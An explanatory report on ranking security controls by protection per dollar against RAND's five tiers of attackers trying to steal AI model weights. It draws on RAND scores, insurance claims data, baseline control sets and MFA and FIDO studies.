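# Which security controls buy the most protection against each tier of attacker on AI developers

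## Attacker tiers, security levels and how to measure protection per dollar

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes of storage, and a developer may spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on the training run that produces them. A thief who copies the files can run the model without its owner's restrictions or monitoring, and the owner cannot take the copy back.

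Developers protect the weights with controls, which are technical, physical or organisational measures that lower the chance of an attack or the harm it does. Some controls are cheap and familiar, such as multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof besides a password at login. Others change how a company works. An air gap, which means a system has no network connection to the outside world, keeps out many attackers but hinders everyone who needs the system. No developer can afford every control at once, so the head of security has to ask where the next dollar most reduces the chance of theft, and by which attackers. An intelligence service with a thousand staff can get past controls that would stop a hobbyist with a downloaded toolkit, and perhaps past every control.

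### Five tiers of attacker, five levels of defence

The usual terms for attacker tiers come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from RAND, an American research organisation. The report sorts attacks into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation.

| Tier | Resources behind one operation | Typical actors |
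| --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; attackers who try everyone and aim at nobody |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000, own tools | Individual professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major existing infrastructure; or an insider with fewer resources and real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
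| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, state resources | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The operation's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. Tiers classify operations rather than actors, so a capable criminal group running an untargeted campaign counts as OC2 for that campaign. The most cyber-capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

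RAND's definitions assign types of actor to the tiers, not specific cases, so the placements here are approximate. A hobbyist who points Metasploit, a toolkit for testing systems against known flaws, at a company's servers is OC1. The makers of the SamSam ransomware worked much like OC2 attackers. Between 2015 and 2018 it entered systems through flaws catalogued from 2010 to 2012, and it had reportedly earned them $5.9 million by 2018. Lapsus$, the group that took source code from Microsoft in 2022, belongs in OC3, and so does a resentful researcher who already has a login. Operation Aurora, a targeted phishing campaign that took trade secrets from Google and other American companies, looks like OC4. The operation against Iran's nuclear programme is a plausible OC5.

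Each tier has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that should stop attackers of the same number. For each level Nevo and colleagues list a benchmark set of controls, and each set includes all the sets below it:

- SL1 is ordinary corporate security: MFA, managed software updates, commercial security products.
- SL2 applies industry best practice everywhere, demands hardware keys for sensitive logins and keeps the weights on servers only.
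- SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and forces authorised users through narrow software interfaces that make copying hard.
- SL4 moves critical protections into hardware. It includes confidential computing, which processes data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator and other software cannot read.
- SL5 keeps the weights, except for production use, on a completely isolated network.

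The definition of SL5 is more tentative than those of the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers (from SL2 upwards, sometimes only "most" of their operations), while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. RAND (2024) judged SL5 unattainable at the time without further development and, probably, help from the national security community. Members of the same team later proposed a national sprint towards it in an essay for IFP, an American think tank. The leading developers' current security levels are not public, as the speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, noted before giving an estimate. This matters for spending because the value of the next control depends on what a firm already has.

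### How RAND scored the attacks

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts (31 according to their conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six came from national security agencies and six from the security industry, and the rest were independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and the literature, they compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to the model weights. The vectors fall into nine categories, including unauthorised code, stolen credentials, supply chains, physical entry and human intelligence. They included a vector if there was evidence of real use, if a majority of the experts who commented on it thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

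The experts then judged how feasible each vector is for each tier. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. The assumed victim is an average technology company with only SL1 defences. The rows below show a selection of the vectors, except for the last two, which count across all 38.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
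| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known flaws with a patch that the firm has not installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using single zero-days (flaws the vendor has not fixed or does not know of) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
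| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks (such as reading stray emissions from equipment) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *Vectors with a score above 1* | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| *Vectors with a score of 4 or 5* | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

A score is the chance that one step brings the attacker closer to the weights. Theft usually takes several steps, so a score is not the chance of theft. Where a vector consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the victim had that defence. The OC3 column describes whichever OC3 actor is best at each vector, so it combines the gang's hacking skill with the insider's access and overstates what any single OC3 attacker can do. The scores are not true averages. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, some gave only qualitative remarks, and the team settled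 on what it called a "center of mass", overruling any claim that known cases contradicted.

According to the report, eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but open to OC4 or OC5. The full table has nine such rows, counting military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5. The others include placed job candidates, side channels, armed break-ins and backdoors deliberately built into access-control products. Controls against these vectors mostly belong to SL4 and SL5, because the team generally put each control in the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on the vector it blocks.

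"Infeasible" is a loose word for a chance of success as high as 20%. If ten attackers each have an independent 10% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The true figure is lower for amateurs who all run the same toolkit, because they tend to fail on the same patched server and so their chances are far from independent. But the number of attackers in a crowded tier still matters, even when each one has a low chance of success.

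All this is expert judgement from 2024, and the experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also agreed more about ordinary hacking than about physical entry, supply chains and human intelligence. They disagreed most about side channels and large stocks of zero-days.

The 2024 scores for the lower tiers, OC1 and OC2, are probably too low by now. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the tier definitions unchanged two years later, but what $1,000 buys has changed. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes two trials on the same set of hacking exercises. In the first, people with AI assistance gained no statistically significant advantage and almost never solved the harder exercises. In the second, the researchers gave the exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running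 the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, and the whole set cost less than $20. These results can't be converted into new scores, because hacking exercises differ from attacks on a defended company.

### The measure

RAND's levels are bundles. They show what a firm should have in place against a given attacker, but not which item in the bundle earns its price, and on that point the experts diverged: they agreed more about which measures belong in a level than about which ones do the "heavy lifting". Ranking single controls takes a different measure:

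**protection per dollar = (p₀ − p₁) × L / C**

Here p₀ is the annual probability of a successful theft before the firm adds the control, p₁ is the annual probability afterwards, L is the loss from a theft, and C is the control's full annual cost.

The formula is closely related to return on security investment, a standard tool in corporate finance. The Association for Financial Professionals' *Calculating Your Return on Security Investments* defines it as expected annual loss times the mitigation rate, minus cost, all divided by cost. If at most one theft happens in a year, the expected annual loss is p₀ × L and the mitigation rate is (p₀ − p₁)/p₀. Their product is (p₀ − p₁) × L, so the return equals protection per dollar minus one, and a control breaks even when its protection per dollar is 1.

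If an attack would cause a loss of $100 million, a $1 million purchase that cuts the annual risk from 20% to 5% avoids $15 of expected loss per dollar spent (0.15 × 100 / 1). A $1 million purchase that cuts a risk from 5% to 4% avoids only $1 per dollar, so it breaks even.

The loss, L, is the least certain number here. Training costs give a sense of scale. Nevo and colleagues cite $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. But the developer keeps its own copy after a theft, so it loses its lead over competitors rather than the training cost, and the public may bear harms that appear in no company's accounts. When nobody can put a dollar figure on the loss, a firm can compare purchases by their cost per percentage point cut from the probability of theft. The first purchase costs about $67,000 a point and the second $1 million a point. The ranking is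 the same as before because L multiplies the benefit of both purchases. A firm can therefore rank its purchases against one attacker without knowing L, but it needs L to decide when to stop buying.

The percentage reductions that vendors advertise can mislead, because their value depends on the starting risk. The first purchase removes 75% of the risk. If the risk had started at 1%, the same purchase would have removed only 0.75 percentage points, at $1.3 million per point.

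The full cost of a control covers purchase, staff and lost productivity, and lost productivity can far exceed the other two. Suppose, with invented figures, that a control costs $200,000 in licences and $300,000 in staff, and takes ten minutes a day from each of 500 researchers. Over 230 working days they lose about 19,000 hours, which at $200 an hour costs $3.8 million, more than seven times the spending on licences and staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who studied how to protect research ideas rather than weights, describe the burden on daily work as minimal at the first two levels, noticeable at the third, and likely to reshape how the organisation operates at the fourth and fifth. A security budget that counts only direct spending will therefore understate the cost of controls most at SL4 and SL5.

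Some controls lower the loss instead of the probability, so the numerator for them is the fall in p × L. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, noted that the value of computer emergency response teams lies partly in handling incidents early and cheaply, which a single return calculation does not capture. This helps less with stolen weights than with ransomware, because an incident team can restore encrypted files but cannot recall a copy. For weights, detection helps mainly when it interrupts exfiltration (the unauthorised copying of data out of the organisation) before it is complete.

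### One control, several values

Both p₀ and p₁ depend on who is attacking, so a control has a separate value at each tier. If a firm fully closed the first three rows of the table above (unpatched flaws, tricked staff and exposed credentials), OC1 would have no vector left with a score above 2, and OC2 none above 3. OC3 would keep ten vectors with a better than 60% chance each, OC4 fifteen and OC5 twenty-six. The same work and spending would remove an amateur's best ways in, but only three of the 29 good options open to a top-priority state operation. Counts of vectors are not probabilities, but it is hard to dispute that these fixes protect less against stronger attackers. Shielding against side channels has the opposite pattern. It adds almost no protection below OC4, because almost nobody there would try that route.

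The two purchases in the worked example could also be a single control that cuts the risk from 20% to 5% against OC2 and from 5% to 4% against OC4. The firm pays once and gets both reductions, so the numerator becomes a sum over tiers, with each reduction multiplied by the loss at that tier. If a theft by a state did fifteen times the damage of a theft by a petty criminal, the one-point reduction at OC4 would be worth as much as the fifteen-point reduction at OC2. Much of the argument about expensive controls depends on this ratio of damages.

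An *annual* probability also depends on how often each kind of attacker tries, which RAND's scores leave out. This frequency is poorly known. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine security experts estimated how much AI would raise the components of one attack scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Their estimates varied far more for quantities (the number of attackers, the yearly attempts per attacker, the impact) than for other components. Measuring what an attack costs the attacker would avoid this problem, but it doesn't work for states, which already own the tools.

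### Three kinds of evidence

The best numbers come from measurements on user accounts. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), a study by Microsoft employees, examined business accounts that Microsoft had reviewed for suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists checked a sample of sessions by hand to see which accounts attackers had taken over. Scaling up to the whole population, the team estimated that attackers had compromised 1.0071% of the accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of those with it, a reduction of 99.22%. For accounts with leaked passwords, the reduction was 98.56%.

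These figures are per account, and a company has many accounts. If it has 1,000 and each is compromised independently, the chance that at least one is compromised drops from near certainty without MFA to about 7.6% with it. That is still a huge reduction, but it is less than 99%. An attacker who compromises one account would also still have much to do before stealing model weights. The comparison is observational, and administrators who turn on MFA probably take more care in other ways, which would inflate the effect. Meyer and colleagues did not sort the compromises by attacker. Since OC1 and OC2 attackers try enormous numbers of logins, the data presumably describe them and some of OC3, and a single patient state operation would be too small a share of the total to notice.

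Insurance data are recorded by firm, which is closer to what a security chief wants. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) studies the two processes that generate these data, underwriting and claims. An insurer asks about a company's controls before selling a policy and later sees which customers claim, so it can compare claim rates between firms with and without a given control. The cautious-firm problem applies here too. The evidence covers attackers up to OC2 and the criminal half of OC3, because extortion and fraud cost firms money. It provides little information about espionage, because a company can't file a claim for copying it hasn't noticed.

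Late discovery and secrecy bias any record of detected attacks. Nevo and colleagues note that most advanced intruders stay in place for years before discovery, and many of their national security interviewees said that the vast majority of top-end state attacks known to them never became public. The evidence on OC4, OC5 and much of the insider risk in OC3 is therefore almost entirely expert judgement.

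It is also at its weakest there. The experts broadly agreed on the contents of SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, RAND recorded views ranging from the claim that SL3 already suffices against every attacker to the claim that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. At either extreme, a further control against OC5 removes no risk, because either none is left or no control works. Spending against OC5 is worthwhile only if the truth lies somewhere between, as most of RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 assume, and any estimate of protection per dollar there should be a wide range.

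## What basic control sets achieve against ordinary criminals

A firm that wants protection from OC1, OC2 and the criminal gangs of OC3 can use the sets of baseline controls that governments and non-profits publish instead of drawing up its own list. These are standard measures recommended to every organisation, and they overlap with much of RAND's SL1 and SL2. Claims about their protection range from covering "the majority of cyberthreats" to covering 98.5% of software flaws, but neither claim comes from counting break-ins. Researchers and insurers who did count incidents mostly found smaller effects, and they had trouble separating the effect of a control from that of being a well-run firm.

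### Three published sets

The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, publishes the control set with the clearest account of which attackers it should stop. Its *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017, last revised in November 2023) covers eight measures: patching applications, patching operating systems, MFA, limits on administrator accounts, application control (only approved programs may run), limits on Microsoft Office macros, locked-down settings in browsers and similar software, and regular backups. Even at the lowest target level, a firm must patch an internet-facing service within 48 hours if the vendor rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists, and within two weeks otherwise.

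Level Zero is for firms with clear weaknesses. Each of the three maturity levels above it assumes a stronger attacker. Like RAND, the Directorate classifies operations rather than actors, but it doesn't use RAND's tiers, so the matches in the last column are approximate.

| Maturity level | Attacker it assumes | Nearest tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Uses public exploits and stolen or guessed passwords on any victim with a common weakness | OC1, and OC2 in untargeted campaigns |
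| Two | Chooses targets more carefully, works on phishing messages, gets around weak MFA | OC2 |
| Three | Relies much less on public tools, adapts to the target's own controls, steals login tokens to get past stronger MFA | OC3 |

The Directorate tells firms to reach the same level on all eight measures before raising any of them further, because the measures compensate for one another's weaknesses. This advice is hard to reconcile with ranking controls individually, including by protection per dollar.

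The claim that the Essential Eight can help to mitigate "the majority of cyberthreats" comes without a figure. The Directorate bases the model on its own experience with threat intelligence, incident response and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). It also says that Level Three will not stop attackers who are willing and able to invest enough time, money and effort. The set also has limits for an AI developer because the Directorate designed it for internet-connected office networks. The rules on macros and browsers protect staff laptops, which can give attackers a route to the model weights but should not store them, and backups do not stop an attacker from copying the weights.

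The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, has a longer list of 18 Controls, which break down into 153 Safeguards (CIS 2021). CIS sorts the safeguards into three implementation groups to show firms where to start. The first, IG1, contains 56 safeguards that every firm should have, and CIS expects the typical IG1 user to be a small or medium-sized firm with little security expertise. IG2 and IG3 are for larger firms that hold more sensitive data and face more sophisticated adversaries, according to CIS's *Essential Cyber Hygiene*. A frontier AI developer fits that description, so IG1 is the minimum it should have.

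Cyber Essentials, the British government's scheme, is the shortest of the three. It covers firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection, and firms need it to win certain government contracts.

### What a 77% coverage figure means

The percentages CIS gives for its controls come from its Community Defense Model. For the first version, CIS picked five important attack types from Verizon's annual report on data breaches and other sources: malware, ransomware, web application hacking, misuse by insiders and targeted intrusions. It listed the techniques attackers would use in each type, taken from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It then worked out which safeguards defend against each technique. In version 2.0, from 2021, IG1 defends against 77% of the techniques across the five types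 and the full set of safeguards defends against 91%, according to Help Net Security's *Cyber defense*.

A technique is one step in an attack, so covering 77% of techniques does not mean stopping 77% of attacks. Suppose an attack takes five steps and the safeguards have an independent 77% chance of blocking each technique. An attacker who knows one technique per step succeeds 0.06% of the time (0.23⁵), while one who can try ten at each step, and needs only one of them to work, succeeds 68% of the time ((1 − 0.77¹⁰)⁵). More skilled attackers tend to have more techniques to try, so the 77% figure probably overstates protection most against the strongest attackers.

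The coverage figures also change when CIS revises its mapping. In version 1.0, CIS found that IG1 covered 100% of the techniques that insiders use, and that the complete set of controls covered 80% of those used in targeted intrusions. When it released version 2.0, CIS reported that IG1 covered 86% of the insider techniques and 83% of those used in targeted intrusions, which is more than the complete set had covered in version 1.0. CIS had revised the controls as well as the mapping between versions, but these changes did not make firms much safer from targeted intrusions.

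If these numbers were success rates, basic hygiene would work better against targeted intruders than against ransomware gangs, for whom Government Technology's *CIS Releases New Data Road Maps to Guide Cyber Upgrades* gives 78%. That is hard to believe. The odd result may arise partly because ATT&CK puts attacks through old, published flaws and attacks through zero-days under the same technique. Patching therefore counts as a defence against both, although it works only against the published flaws.

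The 98.5% figure for Cyber Essentials has a similar problem. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) describes the study behind it, which Such and colleagues published in 2019. The researchers invented four firms and their networks, drew 200 flaws at random from a list of ten thousand real ones, and found that 137 could affect at least one of the firms. The scheme's controls fully or partly mitigated 135 of those 137 flaws, or 98.5%.

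The study assumed that firms install patches promptly, which many don't. It also treated all flaws alike, whereas attackers choose the ones that give them the most access for the least effort. Only about 5% of known flaws are ever exploited, which would be about seven of the 137. The controls would have dealt with all seven if neither of the two flaws they missed was among them, but only five (71%) if both were. The study doesn't show whether attackers exploit those two flaws, and a single open flaw may be enough for a break-in.

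### Counting incidents at real firms

For these reasons, Woods and Seymour collected only studies that linked security measures at real organisations, exposed to real attackers, with outcomes that matter to the organisation. They excluded mathematical models and hypothetical firms. They found 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, and extracted 128 variables with an estimated effect for each. The studies' designs differed too much to compare effect sizes directly, so they grouped similar variables and looked for controls that consistently ranked near the top across studies.

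Attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can interact with a system, was the strongest predictor of incidents, followed by patching speed. MFA, monitoring and user identity management were also associated with fewer incidents, but the evidence was thinner or less consistent. The review found no support for any particular security product as a "silver bullet", and concluded that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has the control.

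Company size explains part of the first result. In a study of companies that host websites, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators together explained another 3%. A firm can close unused services and simplify its systems, but it can't shrink its business for the sake of security. An AI developer can control, among other things, the number of systems from which anyone can reach the weights.

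The ranking is biased toward controls that are easy to measure, which matters more for AI developers than for most firms. The easiest method is to scan a company's systems from the internet, but a scan can't detect internal controls, such as narrow interfaces between researchers and the weights. Their absence from the top of the ranking is therefore not evidence that they work badly.

Only one result in the review comes close to testing a basic set of controls as a whole. Gandal and colleagues surveyed firms in Israel about their controls and the attacks they had suffered in the past year. Firms with six easy controls (a strong password policy, up-to-date software, two-factor authentication, EDR, no software that its vendor has stopped supporting, and encryption) reported attacks in 42% of cases, compared with 80% for the comparison group. EDR (endpoint detection and response) software records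 activity on computers and lets defenders respond. That is a reduction in attacks of about half, far less than 98.5%. However, both the controls and the attacks are self-reported, and firms that watch their systems closely will notice more attacks, which would make the controls look less effective than they are.

### Marsh McLennan's claims data

In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched clients' answers to its security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted reported incidents that caused no insured loss. For each control, it calculated a "signal strength", the probability of an incident among firms without the control divided by the probability among firms with it. Hardening, which here means software that enforces secure settings across a firm's systems, scored highest at 5.58. Privileged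 access management, which limits administrator rights, scored 2.92, and EDR scored 2.23.

A 2025 successor report, *Cybersecurity signals*, ranks the controls differently. The 2025 column below is based on the press release for that report, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), assuming that the release lists the controls in order of rank. The incident rates are calculated from the 2023 ratios, the share of firms with each control, and the overall incident rate of 9.6%, assuming that all three describe the same firms.

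| Control | Ratio, 2023 | Firms that had it, 2023 | Yearly incident rate with / without it | Rank of its category, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardening | 5.58 | 96% | 8% / 45% | 1st |
| Privileged access management | 2.92 | 35% | 4% / 12% | Below 5th |
| EDR | 2.23 | 82% | 8% / 18% | 2nd |
| Logging and monitoring | 2.19 | 88% | 8% / 18% | 3rd |
| Patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% | 5% / 11% | Below 5th |
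| Yearly phishing tests of staff | 1.76 | 89% | 9% / 16% | 4th |
| Incident response planning | Not tested | – | – | 5th |

The widely cited 5.58 ratio for hardening compares the 96% of firms that had it with the 4% that didn't. Nearly half of that 4% would have had an incident that year, but a firm without any enforced settings in 2021 probably lacked many other controls too. Marsh McLennan did not publish the number of firms or a margin of error. If there were 1,000 firms, the ratio rests on 40 without hardening and about 18 incidents among them, and sampling error alone would allow a ratio anywhere from roughly 4 to 8. The other 96% already had hardening, so they could gain nothing by adding it. Privileged access management has a lower ratio, but about two thirds of firms could still have added it, for a possible gain of eight percentage points.

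Even that gain is an upper estimate, because Marsh McLennan tested each control alone. Firms that have one control tend to have the others too, so each control's ratio includes some of the others' effect. Marsh McLennan therefore warns against multiplying the ratios. Multiplying the top three gives 36, which would mean that three controls prevent 97% of incidents. By comparison, Gandal's six controls together were associated with a reduction of about half.

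The patching ratios seem to reflect how careful firms are in general, as well as the effect of patching itself. Firms that aimed to fix "high" severity flaws within a week had a ratio of 2.19, compared with only 1.57 for firms that aimed to fix "critical" flaws within a week. Critical flaws are more dangerous, so fixing them fast should help at least as much. But 53% of firms met the critical target and only 24% met the high one, so firms that met the high target seem to be unusually careful.

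For MFA, the distortion runs the other way and makes the control look less protective than it is. Firms that required MFA for remote logins, administrators and critical data alike had a ratio of 1.44, which is modest next to the 99% reduction per account that Meyer and colleagues found at Microsoft. The separate questions about administrators and critical data gave ratios of 0.85 and 0.84. At face value, the first of these means that MFA for administrators raises the risk. Marsh McLennan interprets ratios below one as no discernible effect, though it interprets ratios above one as protection. A likelier explanation is that big firms are more careful with administrator accounts and also have more incidents. In another insurance study in the Woods and Seymour review, revenue was the best predictor of claims. Woods and Seymour also note that financial firms suffer many attacks despite investing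 heavily in the best controls, because criminals target them more.

Differences between industries also confound the ratios. In the 2023 data, educational institutions were less than half as likely as manufacturers to use privileged access management, and 18.8% of them had an incident, compared with 7.0% of manufacturers. The broker suggests that missing controls explain the incidents. Open campus networks full of students' own devices would produce the same pattern, and testing one variable at a time can't separate the two explanations.

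The answers are self-reported, and some firms probably overstated their controls, because admitting that they lacked one of the broker's key controls could get them refused insurance. This should make controls look less effective, since the incidents at these firms are counted in the "yes" group. The errors therefore don't all bias the ratios in the same direction, and no simple discount will correct them.

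### Why the 2025 ranking differs

Some of the apparent change in the rankings since 2023 comes from a revision to the press release. Marsh McLennan's first version, sent out on August 27, 2025, ranked incident response planning fourth and did not list hardening. A revised copy dated September 1 ranks response planning fifth and hardening, the strongest control of 2023, still first. News reports based on the first version suggest that hardening had dropped off the list.

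Response planning was absent from Marsh McLennan's 2023 ranking because the broker tested only controls that it expected to affect how often incidents happen, and it expected response planning to affect their severity. The control entered the ranking in 2025, when firms that rehearsed for breaches turned out to be 13% less likely to have a serious incident. A rehearsal cannot stop a break-in directly, but Marsh McLennan suggests that the exercises expose gaps which firms then fix. It's at least as plausible that firms with the time to rehearse are well run in general.

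Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that adoption had also changed, with MFA reaching 90 to 100% of firms and EDR 91%. When almost every firm has a control, having it no longer distinguishes safe firms from unsafe ones, even if it protects them all, so the broker asked more about the quality of the controls. Phishing-resistant MFA, whose second proof works only on the genuine site, was associated with a 9% lower breach likelihood than other MFA. Each additional 25% of computers with EDR was associated with a further 10% decrease. If the EDR decreases compound, full coverage corresponds to a 34% lower likelihood than no coverage, compared with the 55% implied by the 2023 ratio for EDR.

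The questions may have changed between the two years, since the broker updates them as threats change, according to Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks*. Computer Weekly's *Incident response planning cuts the risk of claiming on cyber security insurance* puts the share of firms with target times for patching at 89% for both high and critical flaws, up from 24% and 53% respectively. The 2023 figures counted only firms with a seven-day target, while the 2025 figures seem to count any target, so much of the increase may come from the change in definition. The article says the two years can't really be compared directly, which seems right. Hardening, EDR and monitoring did well both times, which is some evidence that they help, but the order of the controls below them is very weak evidence of their relative value.

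### What it costs to avoid an incident

CIS has done the most to price its basic set, IG1. According to slides from CIS (2026), IG1 requires 16 kinds of tools and 10 written policies. CIS's *The Cost of Cyber Defense* (2025) estimates the cost from licence prices, which are only part of the total. A generous ceiling is 1% of revenue, based on a common rule of thumb that IT spending is 5% of revenue and security is a fifth of the IT budget. For a firm with $20 million in revenue, that would be $200,000 a year.

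*Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports a median loss of nearly $3 million per breach, up from $190,000 fifteen years earlier. The average is higher because the worst tenth of events in 2024 averaged over $28 million. If both figures describe the same set of events, the worst tenth contributes over $2.8 million to the average and the rest of the upper half at least about $1.2 million, so the average is at least about $4 million.

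If the 9.6% incident rate in Marsh McLennan's data describes firms that already have the basic controls, and those controls cut incidents in the proportion Gandal and colleagues found, from 80 to 42, then a firm without them would have an 18.3% chance of an incident each year. The controls would therefore remove 8.7 percentage points. At $200,000 a year, **each avoided incident would cost about $2.3 million**. Protection per dollar would be 1.3 with the median loss and 1.7 with the $4 million average, so the controls would save somewhat more than they cost.

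These inputs come from different populations, and the result depends heavily on the effectiveness figure. If CIS's 77% coverage were a true success rate, the cost per avoided incident would fall to about $620,000, just over a quarter of the first estimate. Under the first set of assumptions, a firm with $50 million in revenue would pay $5.8 million per avoided incident. It would lose money unless its incidents were also more costly than average, which they probably would be.

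This calculation leaves out an AI developer's main asset, its model weights, because no insurer has a history of claims for stolen frontier weights. But if baseline controls already pay for themselves by reducing losses from ordinary crime, they also reduce the risk of weight theft by OC1 and OC2 attackers at no extra cost. This is a strong reason to buy them first, even with such rough estimates.

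### How little a state intrusion would change these numbers

The ratios would look almost the same even if a control did nothing against states. Among 1,000 firms with the 2023 figures for EDR, 820 have it and suffer about 64 incidents, while 180 lack it and suffer about 32. If state operations broke into five more firms, spread evenly across the 1,000, and EDR made no difference, the ratio would fall from 2.23 to 2.16. That shift is too small to detect in a sample of that size.

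In practice, most of the five would go unnoticed and so never enter the data. Larger samples of the same kind would measure the effect on criminals more precisely but would still contain hardly any state operations.

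## Multifactor authentication and security keys

MFA has the most contradictory record of the baseline controls. Microsoft's data show a 99% reduction in account takeovers, but in Marsh McLennan's 2023 claims data, firms that required MFA almost everywhere had only about 30% fewer incidents. Both numbers could be roughly right, because blocking the use of stolen passwords prevents only some break-ins.

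### From a stolen password to a break-in

Attackers can guess common passwords across thousands of accounts, try passwords that leaked from other sites, or lure staff to a fake login page. Guessing is by far the most common method. More than 97% of the identity attacks in Microsoft's 2025 data targeted passwords, and identity attacks rose 32% in the first half of that year, according to The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*.

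If a password is all the site asks for, the attacker can now log in as the employee. The login looks ordinary, and it opens the employee's email, documents and perhaps source code, where the attacker can look for further credentials that lead closer to the weights. A second factor interrupts this at the login, but the types differ in what they stop:

- **Text message.** The site sends a one-time code to the employee's phone. Someone who has only guessed the password is stuck, but an attacker can persuade the phone company to move the number to another SIM card, or ask for the code on a fake page.
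- **App code.** An app computes a short-lived code from the time and a secret it shares with the site. This removes the phone company from the process, but the employee can still type the code into a fake page.
- **Push prompt.** The employee taps "approve" in an app. A tired or distracted employee may approve a login that the attacker started.
- **FIDO key or passkey.** A small USB device, or the phone or laptop itself, signs a message from the site. FIDO is an open login standard, and a passkey is a FIDO credential that replaces the password or backs it up. The employee has no code to give away.

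Fake pages can defeat codes because the attacker can pass them on immediately. Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *New research*, a post on Google's security blog, show a page that checks the victim's password against the real site in real time and then asks for the text-message code. FIDO prevents this by tying the login to the site's address:

1. At registration, the device creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys for one site, such as lab.example. The private key stays in the device, and the site stores the public key.
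2. At each login, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser gives the device the challenge and the address of the page that is actually open.
4. The device looks for a private key registered to that address. If it has one, it waits for the employee's touch and signs the challenge and the address.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and address are its own.

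Suppose the employee lands on lab-login.example, and the attacker forwards a genuine challenge from lab.example. The browser passes the fake address to the device, which has no key for it, so the attacker gets no signature even if the employee notices nothing. A signature from an earlier login doesn't work either, because the challenge has changed.

Passkeys work the same way, but many sync between a user's devices through an Apple or Google account. Someone who takes over that account may get the passkey too. A passkey bound to a hardware key stays on that key, so it is the better choice for anyone who can access the weights.

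### What Microsoft and Google measured

The 99.22% reduction in the Microsoft study depends heavily on how the team extrapolated from the suspicious accounts it reviewed to all business accounts. Meyer and colleagues report 15,195 confirmed compromises without MFA and 1,525 with it, a tenfold difference. The published rates suggest that the two populations were about the same size. The difference grew to more than a hundredfold because the team estimated that its reviewers had seen about 2.6% of all compromises with MFA but only 0.2% of those without. If the reviewers had seen the same share of both, the reduction would be about 91%.

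The 98.56% figure for leaked passwords comes from a simpler count. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, the team found 7,861 that had MFA and where attackers had tried the leaked password. MFA failed on 1.44% of them, or about 113 accounts. The failure rate was 1.66% for text messages, 0.99% for app codes and 0.97% for push prompts, so moving from text messages to an app would prevent about 40% of the text-message failures. The team did not measure hardware keys.

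Google's study covered consumer accounts, but it is more useful for comparing attacker tiers because it separated attacks by type. The percentages below are the shares of attacks that each challenge stopped.

| Second factor | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-message code | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's device | 100% | 99% | 90% |

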